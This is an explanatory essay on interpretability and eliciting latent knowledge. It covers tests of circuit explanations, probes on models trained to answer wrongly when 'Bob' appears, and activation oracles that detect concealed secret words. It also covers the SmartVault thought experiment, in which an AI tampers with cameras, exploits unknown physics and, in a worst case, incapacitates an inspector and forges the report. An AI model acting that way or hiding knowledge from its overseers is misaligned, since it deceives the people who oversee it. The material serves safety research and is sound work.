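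Friedman and colleagues suggest that including new kinds of input when building the simplified model might reduce some of the differences between it and the original network. This requires knowing which inputs to include, and the method could still discard a feature that varies little but matters a lot. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time, so their results don't show how simplifying a whole circuit would affect the match.

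Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent another network's activations as combinations of a few learned features. These features often look easier to interpret than neurons. In a small automated test on image models, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a 74% success rate for interpreting 100 features, compared with 28% for 100 neurons. But the test measured whether the images for each feature had something in common, and the BERT neurons had passed a similar test on each dataset separately.

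There are also reasons to doubt that such features describe the network itself. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite findings that autoencoders can learn different features when their training starts from different random values, and that autoencoders give plausible interpretations even of untrained networks.

### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

Researchers found the problem in BERT and the bracket network by giving them new inputs, but some tasks are so small that no new inputs exist. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. "Multiplying" two permutations means doing one after the other, which has the same result as some single permutation. Several teams trained networks with one hidden layer to name that permutation. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs, so anyone can check a network's answer to all of them.

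Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Addition on a 12-hour clock is an easier case of the same algorithm. Each hour corresponds to a rotation by 30 degrees, which a small matrix describes. To add 5 and 9 hours, the algorithm multiplies the matrices for 150 and 270 degrees, giving a rotation by 420 degrees, which is the same as 60. It then scores every possible answer by how closely its rotation matches this one. The score is twice the cosine of the angle between the two rotations, so 2 o'clock gets the maximum of 2, 3 o'clock gets about 1.73 and 8 o'clock gets −2.

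Permutations also correspond to matrices. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, the score for a possible answer c to the pair a, b is

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the correct product.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. They compared the network's scores with the algorithm's on every pair, and two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance. When they kept only this part of the scores, the network's loss fell by 70%. Removing the component of the hidden layer's activity for the product of the main matrices raised the loss from 0.00000238 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing components that the algorithm does not use left the loss unchanged.

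In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup for permutations of five and six objects and arrived at a different algorithm. They noticed that almost every neuron produced only a few distinct values before its final step, and that these values sorted the permutations into sets called *cosets*. For example, all the permutations that move the fifth object to the first place form one coset.

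In one of their examples, a neuron helps to determine whether two shuffles together move the fifth card to the first place. The first shuffle moves that card to one of five places, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5 respectively. The second shuffle moves a card from one of the five places to the first, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for starting places 1 to 5. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the two places match, which is when the fifth card ends up first.

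The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to catch the cases it misses. The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify the permutation. In this account, the network finds the answer by eliminating the other possible answers.

Both algorithms give the correct product for all 14,400 pairs, so, as with XOR, only evidence about the network's internals could distinguish them, and both teams already had such evidence. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is very hard to be confident in an explanation, even in a setting this simple.

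### Comparing explanations by what they can prove

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove, without running it on every input, that it gets most answers right. The test uses a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong.

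The verifier builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the next best score in this network, and how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead is 10 points and the difference can reduce it by at most 6, the real network must also be right. The verifier counts the pairs for which this holds.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Checking every pair of permutations took 2.20 seconds on average and gave each network's exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. A verifier based on the coset explanation couldn't guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. That explanation leaves many details of the weights unspecified, and in the worst case those details could change the outputs by more than the correct answer's lead over the other answers.

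They did not report a separate figure for the matrix algorithm. Their criticism of it is that Chughtai and colleagues identified what goes into the hidden layer and what comes out, but left the multiplication in between as a black box. They say neither earlier explanation gave them a useful guarantee by itself.

Their own explanation combines the two. The network's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, just as rotating a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its corners. In the most common case for five objects, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 5 × 5 pairs of vectors. When every pair has a neuron, the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to check the idealized network.

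This verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, but the guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks lacked the structure that the explanation describes. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The combined explanation also accounts for a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. Wu and colleagues point out that the common kind can work with a set of five vectors, while the other needs ten. A complete circuit therefore takes at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the other.

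Both earlier teams described the individual neurons correctly, but they mistook their descriptions for complete accounts of how the neurons work together. All 100 networks had both the matrix structure and the coset structure, and a function with both properties must have the form that Wu and colleagues describe.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than the 0% suggests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may have used unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, and they do not regard a poor guarantee as strong evidence against an explanation. They do consider a tight guarantee strong evidence for one, although another explanation might do equally well.

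Wu and colleagues give a similar warning about interventions. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support their account that the network uses the coset algorithm. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been using that algorithm, and the results also seemed to support the coset account.

### Testing explanations under controlled shifts and during training

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as scientific hypotheses that predict when a network will generalize, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behavior. They recommend controlled shifts, which are new inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should not. For the bracket network, new arrangements at familiar depths are one such shift, because matching by depth still gives the right answer and recalling a memorized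 arrangement does not.

Their other proposal is to study how a mechanism develops during training. For example, neurons that respond to only one class of object had seemed a promising way to interpret image networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that such neurons damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) later explained them as a remnant of early training. The neurons had seemed important when researchers looked only at the finished network.

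Chughtai and colleagues used a record of training to separate two mechanisms that both fit a permutation network's training data. They measured how well the network performed using only its general matrix algorithm, and how well it performed on its training pairs without that algorithm. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the matrix algorithm, and performed well on other pairs only as the memorized solution faded.

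A training record helps researchers choose between rival explanations only if the explanations imply different courses of training. Researchers also need saved copies of the network from many stages, and preferably from several training runs. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that high-level mechanisms stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, while the neurons involved change considerably. Other work, including experiments by Li and colleagues on networks that classify strings of parentheses, found that even the high-level mechanism can vary between training runs.

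*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a related problem. It re-examines "hallucination neurons", a small group of neurons whose activity is supposed to indicate that a language model is making something up, and reports that a small selection of neurons can be highly predictive without being the only selection that works. The selection method trains a classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, then keeps the neurons with nonzero weights. If two neurons carry almost the same signal, the classifier needs only one of them, and minor differences in the data can determine which.

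The study therefore recommends separating the claim that a set of neurons predicts hallucination from the claim that the mechanism is located in those neurons. A classifier may work on a second dataset because the signal is spread across the network, even if a new search on that dataset would select different neurons. Comparing the neurons selected on each dataset is a better test of whether the mechanism is the same.

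These cases show that convincing explanations can fail, but not how often. Researchers have more reason to publish a surprising failure than a routine confirmation. The studies that report rates are narrow. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random, but from only one layer of one model, and the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues studied all learned the same task.

Even a reliable failure rate for explanations of one network might not apply to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that researchers generally hope to find mechanisms that recur across models, in reply to the objection that this would not matter because interpretability only describes individual models. Estimating the failure rate of explanations in general would require a sample that covers many networks and tasks, chosen before anyone knew which explanations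 would fail and tested on inputs that were not used to produce them.

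## Adding inputs on which the explanations disagree

Researchers found the errors in the explanations of BERT and the bracket network by observing what each network did with new inputs. But in the SmartVault, a forged camera signal would expose the human simulator only if someone could label it correctly, and people who see only the video and the actions cannot.

Christiano and colleagues go through three increasingly ambitious ways of getting better labels and find a case in which each of them fails.

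### Labels from the person who did the tampering

A trusted human could operate the vault's actuators and try to fool observers. The operator, not the observers, would then answer the questions about what happened.

The operator knows more than an equally clever observer because the operator chose the actions for their effect. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator finds weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who suspects tampering thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were used, and decides that the video is genuine. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, which increases its training loss, while the translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has detected the tampering.

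But the observer would understand the plan if the operator explained it, since the plan uses only human ideas. A reporter could therefore imitate an ideal observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. Doing this perfectly would take far too much computation, so the reporter that survives in the counterexample does the best inference it can, in human concepts, from the predicted video. It misses tampering in training only when the predictor has missed it too, and the translator is also wrong in those cases, so no training example favors the translator any more.

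The two reporters disagree later, when the AI that runs the vault uses something no human knows. For example, it might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The translator then reports the tampering, while the other reporter reports that nothing is wrong.

### Better science, and its price

If humans lack some of the concepts they need, AI assistants might help them learn these. Researchers have proposed training such assistants through debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, or by splitting tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. A human operator who has learned from the assistants could then carry out and correctly label forms of tampering that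 nobody could have thought of before.

The same kind of reporter still fits the training data, now by doing its best inference in the improved concepts. It fails if the predictor has still learned something that the assisted humans do not know, which could happen because the predictor and the humans learn in different ways. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, makes whatever changes improve the predictions, whereas people change their theories in ways they can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why both should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Their example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

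This counterexample assumes limited computation, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without safeguards. Doing much more assisted science might overcome the counterexample for a particular predictor, though nobody could easily tell when they had done enough.

### Adopting whichever model predicts best

People could use a search procedure to improve their own model of the world instead of waiting for science to advance. A speculative proposal called *imitative generalization* would train a function to predict the forecasts a person would make after adopting each possible change to the human Bayes net, then search for the change that leads to the best forecasts. The person would use the resulting net to operate the vault and label the data.

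For this to work, the new net has to keep the old concepts. It might add an account of transistors, for example, while leaving "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that predicts best may not contain a node for either concept. A person who adopted it would predict the video extremely well but couldn't say anything about the diamond.

A network that tracks only atoms would be a tidy example of this mismatch, as would one that forecasts social change from unfamiliar principles and never represents what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry more about untidy mismatches, where the network's internal values don't correspond to any concept a person would recognize. They point out that people can already identify some of the structure inside large language models but not much of the rest.

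They do not think this settles the matter. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, finding the tables and chairs in it might take far less time than writing it would have, because the right correspondence might be obvious once someone thought of it. But they want to explain how people would recognize the right correspondence in any net, and they can't. The person with the new net therefore has the same problem that the designers of the reporter started with, which is that the model predicts well but there is no agreed way to tell which of its values stand for the diamond.

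### Why labeling mistakes favor the simulator

The simulator, a reporter that copies the process that produced the labels, can match wrong labels as well as right ones, while the translator matches only the right ones. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, matter little because no reporter can predict them, so they raise every reporter's loss by about the same amount. A mistake that most people would make raises only the translator's loss, because the simulator copies it.

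Suppose each systematic mistake in the labels adds one unit to the translator's loss and none to the simulator's. Without a penalty that favors the translator, a single mistake is enough to give the simulator the lower loss. If designers find a penalty that gives the translator an advantage of 50 units, then with a million labels the translator has the lower loss only if fewer than 50 of them contain such a mistake, an error rate below 0.005%.

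Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treat mistakes as the lesser difficulty, because training could produce the simulator even if every label were right. They also think there are good ways to reduce the damage, and they describe several:

- Training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative answer is better. This removes the cost of arbitrary differences in wording or emphasis.
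- A second AI could point out ways in which a label might be wrong. If the labeler then becomes unsure, the designers drop the example.
- A reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas one that needs a billion examples must have almost perfect labels. The difficulty is that the translator may need a lot of data in exactly the hard cases, where translation is complicated.
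- Designers could look for the few examples that push the reporter toward simulation and then recheck or discard them. To do this they need some inputs, kept out of the training data, on which the two reporters disagree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, gives the mistakes more weight. As Christiano and colleagues report his view, the difficulty looks manageable in current systems, but a sufficiently powerful learner will model the person who provides the labels, because that is the best way to predict them. They disagree partly about which question to answer first, since Christiano and colleagues want to know how large an advantage the translator can be given before they decide how clean the data must be.

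### Networks trained to give wrong answers for Bob

In an experiment, researchers can withhold correct labels from training and use them afterwards to grade the result. Mallen and Belrose (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* with eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model further on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models. Each learns to judge statements correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a wrong rule when "Bob" appears. For addition problems, the wrong rule is to accept a result only if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 25 = 47 is accepted and 12 + 25 = 37 is rejected.

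The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's latent state. These probes compute only a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. The researchers trained them only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt.

On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's upcoming answer are nearly always the same, so a probe trained on those questions might have learned to read either one. Bob's questions separate the two possibilities, because a probe will reproduce Bob's mistakes if it reads the model's upcoming answer but not if it reads what the model has computed about the statement.

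The values below are AUROCs, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe's weights are the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. This kind of probe did best on average.

| Hard questions | Model's own output with Bob | Probe with Bob | Model's own output with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
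| Average | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Addition | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

If Alice's score marks what the model can do on hard questions, the probe recovered on average 0.13 of the 0.21 gap, or about 62%. The gain came mostly from tasks like addition, where Bob's rule does the most harm. On the science questions, Bob's output was already almost as good as Alice's, and the probe did not improve on it.

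Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth under either name, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and Belrose therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well on its own training distribution as a probe on any other layer. This rule requires no labels from Bob's questions.

Adding unlabeled questions did not help. Two of the methods learn mostly without labels, by comparing the model's activations for a statement and its negation. When the researchers trained them on questions of every kind, including Bob's hard ones, their average scores on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.66 to 0.61 for one method and 0.63 for the other.

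The experiment is encouraging because it shows that a network can go on representing the right answer while it outputs a wrong one, and that a probe trained only on easy cases can often find the right answer. But probes trained on Bob's labels kept predicting Bob's answers when Alice was in the prompt, so the networks also represented a mistaken person's opinion even when they had no immediate use for it. This is a reason for caution, because a human simulator could exploit such a representation. Bob's rules are also much simpler than human misunderstandings, and the researchers gave the models both the right and the wrong answers in training, so the test never required a network to have knowledge that its trainers lacked.

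### Reporters that describe activations in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained to answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. These models are much closer than probes to the reporter in the SmartVault.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it is meant to explain. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and some placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, the researchers add an activation from the target model at each placeholder:

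h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so the oracle can take in activations of very different sizes. Training then uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model has received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the task of predicting the words just before or after the activations.

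The researchers tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Extra training had taught each of 20 models to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle received activations from a conversation in which the word did not appear, and its own training had included no activations from models with such extra training. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, a model secretly followed encoded instructions. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

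Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and usually give an answer even when they have little information. An oracle's answer also doesn't describe the mechanism behind it, so a user can't check the steps.

### Whether a describer uses the network's state or only the text

Activations contain a great deal of information about the text that produced them, so a describer could reconstruct the text from them and then answer from its own general knowledge, without learning anything about how the target model understood it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether describers provide any *privileged* information, meaning information that someone can get only by looking inside the model.

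The researchers began with a standard test in which the describer receives activations for a subject, such as a country, and must name a related fact, such as its currency. They compared a trained describer with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the text. With one model, both were right 64% of the time on average. With another, the describer scored 61% and the copy 68%. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary model. That model named the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 78% for a describer that read activations from the same layer. The describer was better at naming athletes' sports, scoring 83% to the other model's 76%.

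Someone can pass the test by reading the text alone, so these results don't show whether the describers used the target model's state.

To separate the two possibilities, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, which were not in the describer's training data. In one version, each person's country and favorite foods matched stereotypes about their name, and the trained describer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its score fell to 3%. Describers given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts did better at naming the original, stereotypical answers than the ones that model had learned. In a version with invented names and attributes, every score was zero.

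The researchers also ran the reverse test, giving the knowledge to the describer instead of the target model. A describer that reported only what the target model knew should have scored zero, but the trained describer named the "right" attributes 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these answers could have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most about ten possible values, but even a lucky guess from the describer's own list of values is not a report on the target model.

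This is the SmartVault problem in a form researchers can measure. A describer might reconstruct the text and answer with what a reader would infer from it, as the human simulator does with the predicted video, or it might read what the target model has learned about a person, as the direct translator does. The two describers give the same answers to ordinary questions but different answers on the shuffled biographies. The researchers can grade those answers because they planted the facts.

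Karvonen and colleagues ran their oracles on their own version of the shuffled test. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% on the open models, and accuracy reached 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained only the person's name, so the oracles must have used something in the target model's state at least sometimes.

It is harder to say how good 14% is. A target model that had learned the biographies answered more than 80% of open questions about them correctly, but it did little better than guessing when they were asked as yes-or-no questions. The activations may therefore not have contained the facts in any stable form. In Li and colleagues' work, even linear probes recovered only part of the information. These tests don't show whether a low score comes from a poor oracle or from activations that contain little of the information.

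### Training a reporter on what the text does not contain

Researchers can also use questions of this kind for training. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) took texts in which a model reasons step by step and cut each one in two. Another language model then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the model's activations at the cut. An oracle that only reconstructs the first part should do badly on such questions.

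Replacing the older question set with this one raised the oracle's score on a new collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Further changes, such as using activations from five neighboring layers, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues consider the improved oracles only marginally more capable but substantially more useful, because their answers became more specific. They say the oracles still make things up frequently. When they trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles consistently did no better than simple linear probes.

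The method takes its labels from the model's own later text, so no one has to judge the hidden facts. But that text may be false. If a model worked out that the diamond was gone but then wrote that it was safe, this training would reward the oracle for predicting the false statement.

Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle each question ten times and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. Requiring agreement filters out wild guesses, but it would not filter out a human simulator, which could give the same wrong answer every time.

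### Training several solutions to disagree

Each of these tests needed someone who already suspected the rival explanation. Li and colleagues shuffled the biographies because they thought a describer might rely on stereotypes. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes how to find inputs on which explanations disagree without such a suspicion, by training several solutions that agree on the labeled data and differ elsewhere.

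The method needs labeled *source data* and unlabeled *target data* from the situations in which people want to use the classifier. Suppose every labeled photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, while some of the unlabeled ones show cows on beaches. A network with several output branches, or heads, learns to classify the labeled photographs with every head. Training reduces the sum

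error on source data + λ₁ · dependence between heads on target data + λ₂ · regularizer

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms. The dependence term measures *mutual information*, or how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If two heads each say "cow" half the time and always agree, their mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they always give opposite answers, since either answer then reveals the other. It is zero when the answers are independent, so training pushes the heads toward different features and not toward simple contradiction. The regularizer keeps a head from meeting this demand trivially, for instance by saying "cow" to everything.

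One head might use the animal's shape and another the background. In the second stage, the method selects the target inputs on which the heads disagree most, obtains their labels, and keeps the most accurate head. Labeling a photograph of a cow on a beach would help choose between these two heads, but labeling another photograph of a cow on grass would not, because both heads would classify it as a cow.

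Applying this to reporters would automate the search for an input like the forged signal. The unlabeled data would already have to include something like a forgery, and someone would have to be able to label it once the heads disagree. The SmartVault may not meet these requirements. The heads also might not split between translation and simulation, because many functions fit the labeled data and two heads could satisfy the training objective by disagreeing about something unimportant.

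### When to heed a single warning

Disagreement can be useful even if nobody can settle it. Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different data and different penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. They would also want labels from people who tend to make different mistakes, and a small set of labels produced with extreme care.

They trust the minority because a reporter that does well in training but fails on new inputs has most likely learned something close to human simulation, and a simulator errs by reporting no problem when a human would see none. If one reporter flags tampering that no human would have noticed, simulation doesn't explain the warning, so it probably comes from the predictor's own state. Mallen and Belrose similarly argue that a new method for reading a network's knowledge is worth having even if it is no more accurate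 than existing sources, as long as it makes its mistakes on different inputs.

According to Christiano and colleagues, this reasoning fails as soon as training rewards reporters for giving alarming answers or for being diverse for its own sake. *Diversify and Disambiguate* deliberately trains its heads to differ. Suppose ten such heads each report tampering in 10% of plans, and training has made their reports independent. At least one head will then report tampering in about 65% of plans, whether or not anything is wrong. A head may therefore report tampering only because training required it to differ from the others.

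Reporters trained in the recommended way can also raise too many false alarms, though for a different reason. If 20 reporters each independently flag 1% of safe plans, the rule rejects about 18% of safe plans. If all 20 have learned to simulate humans, none will flag the forged signal.

It would make sense to use heads trained to disagree for suggesting inputs worth labeling, and reporters trained separately, with no reward for disagreeing, for providing warnings.

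### Inputs that nobody can label or produce in advance

People may be unable to label an input even when a search can produce it. The vault's search procedure can generate thousands of plans whose predicted videos look good, and a disagreement search could pick out the ones on which the reporters' answers differ. People still couldn't reliably label the most sophisticated plans.

Other inputs will not appear until the system is in use. Nobody can stage an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human has discovered, and a predictor trained on weaker plans may never have represented such a fact. Researchers can plant hidden facts in a model, as Li and colleagues did, but humans made up those facts and could have looked them up. A reporter that reads planted facts correctly may still fall back on human concepts when an input involves something humans have no concept for.

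The training data therefore differs from the most important inputs in that somebody was able to check it. A capable system might detect this difference. Christiano and colleagues suggest training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that the predictor can't reliably infer what human evaluators can find out.

Someone could also walk into the vault and look. Christiano and colleagues count such a visitor as one more sensor, and in their worst case, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the inspection report itself.

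## Preferring explanations that are simpler, faster or more specific

When nobody can label the inputs on which two reporters disagree, designers can still change what training rewards. They add a regularizer to the error on the labeled answers, so that training minimizes

answer loss + λ × penalty

The penalty depends on how the reporter works, for example on its running time or the size of its weights. The positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that is lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator.

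If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have an answer loss of zero, so their totals differ only because of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 30 for the translator and 40 for the simulator. The translator then has the lower total for every positive λ. If the penalties were swapped, the simulator would have the lower total instead.

The size of λ matters again once labels contain mistakes. If mistakes add 2 units to the translator's loss and none to the simulator's, the translator's advantage of 10, multiplied by λ, outweighs the added loss only if λ is greater than 0.2. But a very large λ can favor a third reporter that does almost nothing except answer "yes" to everything. Gradient descent may also fail to find the reporter with the lowest total.

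### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including every concept and the relationships between concepts, while the direct translator only has to specify how to find each concept in the predictor's latent state. The translator looks simpler, so a penalty on complexity should favor it. One such penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights.

Designers could strengthen the effect by training a reporter for only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, whereas a simulator still needs most of the human model to work out what a person would believe.

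Preferring simpler explanations may not favor the translator, because its complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human model. For example, to count the people in a room, the translator has to identify people among solid bodies if the predictor represents the room that way. If the predictor represents the room as molecules, atoms or physical fields, each further layer makes the translation longer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks, whose inner workings look very complex.

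A simulator can also add less complexity and computation than its description suggests, because a predictor that forecasts scenes containing people probably already has a model of how people think, which the reporter can reuse. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because preventing the reuse would not solve the problem, since a reporter could still include its own model of people.

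In the Game of Life example, the translator's list of cell patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, while the simulator's rules for how the objects behave grow more slowly.

Suppose, for example, that an object covers n cells and the translator needs one bit per cell, or n bits in total. Suppose also that the simulator needs 500 bits for the human rules, plus log₂ n bits for each of twenty numbers they use, such as sizes and speeds. The simulator then needs 500 + 20 log₂ n bits in total.

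| Cells in the object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 633 |
| 690 | 690 | 689 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 766 |

A complexity penalty favors the translator for objects smaller than about 690 cells and the simulator for larger ones. The calculation assumes the cell patterns are irregular. If a pattern of 10,000 cells were one small tile repeated many times, the translator could store only the tile and the number of repetitions. So the counterexample needs objects that are complicated at the level of cells but behave simply at the level people observe.

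### Computation time

A simulator must run inference through the human model to answer even one question, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. This suggests penalizing the time a reporter takes.

Translation can become slow too. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, a reporter that does even a little computation for each node does an enormous amount in total. In the Game of Life, a translator that checks whether a pattern is present takes time proportional to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that the observers' counts become coarser as the objects become larger, so the time a simulator needs to compare a human account with the counts grows more slowly.

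The translator has a lasting advantage because it can reuse the predictor's inference, while a simulator that does the best inference it can in human concepts has to do that inference itself. The size of this advantage depends on the training questions. If they require only easy inference in human concepts, the simulator needs little computation, however large the predictor becomes. Some harder questions also give the translator no advantage. If the answer depends on the contents of an encrypted message, for example, the predictor can't work it out, so the translator has nothing to reuse.

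A training question would be useful if the predictor had already solved it, solving it again in human concepts would take a long time, and a person could still label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that translation is the fastest method on some set of such questions, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

They would also accept a partial success. If the fastest reporter used translation as one step among several, it might still give wrong answers, but it would contain a translator that designers might find a way to extract.

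### Values the predictor computes late

The predictor produces the predicted video at the end of its computation. A simulator needs this video, while a translator can often use values computed earlier. A third penalty therefore counts the work the predictor has to do to produce the values that the reporter reads. It also counts the reporter's own work, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating all the later steps itself.

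Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears an hour later. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer "no" until the predictor has computed the tear, because a person watching the video would notice the theft only once the screen tears.

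In the opposite case, the predictor can infer what people will believe before it computes what happens to the diamond. For example, a robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and she will then take the diamond only if she can do so without leaving any clue. Once she has hacked the camera, the predictor can infer that no human will believe the diamond is gone, but it hasn't yet computed whether she will take it.

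A reporter can save time here by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will believe it is safe. People's beliefs are correct on the training data, so accepting the second kind of argument doesn't reduce accuracy there. If doing so ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it. With a huge predictor, computing even one more value takes so long that a long search for a shortcut can still save time overall. The reporter then answers "yes" in the hacked-camera case, whether or not the robber takes the diamond.

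### Compatibility with many predictors

A translator depends on how a particular predictor represents the world. For example, it might determine whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have equal values. If those nodes represented something else, the translator's answers would no longer make sense. A simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

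Ideally, the penalty would include the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter works well. Nobody can count them, so the pseudocode instead estimates how much simpler a predictor could be and still work with the same reporter. Write P for the weights of the actual predictor, P* for those of an alternative found by search, and R for the reporter's weights. Then

L(P) = C(P, R) + ‖P‖²

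penalty = L(P) − L(P*) + ‖R‖²

The terms have the following meanings:

- C(P, R) measures how bad a human would judge the reporter's answers to be when the reporter reads P's latent state and the human sees a video that P generated. It is zero if the human finds nothing wrong.
- ‖P‖² is the sum of the squares of the predictor's weights and serves as a measure of its complexity.
- L(P*) is the lowest value of L that a search finds when it starts from P, changes the predictor's weights and leaves the reporter alone.
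- L(P) − L(P*) is therefore the part of the predictor's complexity that the reporter doesn't need.
- ‖R‖² is the reporter's own complexity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor's complexity is 1,000. The translator's is 300, and the simplest predictor that works with it has a complexity of 800. The simulator's is only 150, but it works with a predictor as simple as 100. If all the answers look right to a human, C is zero, and the penalties are

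translator: 1,000 − 800 + 300 = 500

simulator: 1,000 − 100 + 150 = 1,050

The formula now favors the translator, although a penalty on the reporter's complexity alone would have favored the simulator. Christiano and colleagues justify the formula by pointing out that the translator's weights, in describing how human concepts appear in the predictor, also describe part of the predictor.

A bad reporter can defeat this by memorizing what the predictor looks like. It checks whether it is reading the expected predictor, simulates a human if so, and gives nonsense answers otherwise. The check takes little time because one random spot check before each question is enough. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, but it has to store a description of that predictor, which raises its own complexity from 150 to 1,150 in the example above. Its penalty is then 1,000 − 1,000 + 1,150 = 1,150.

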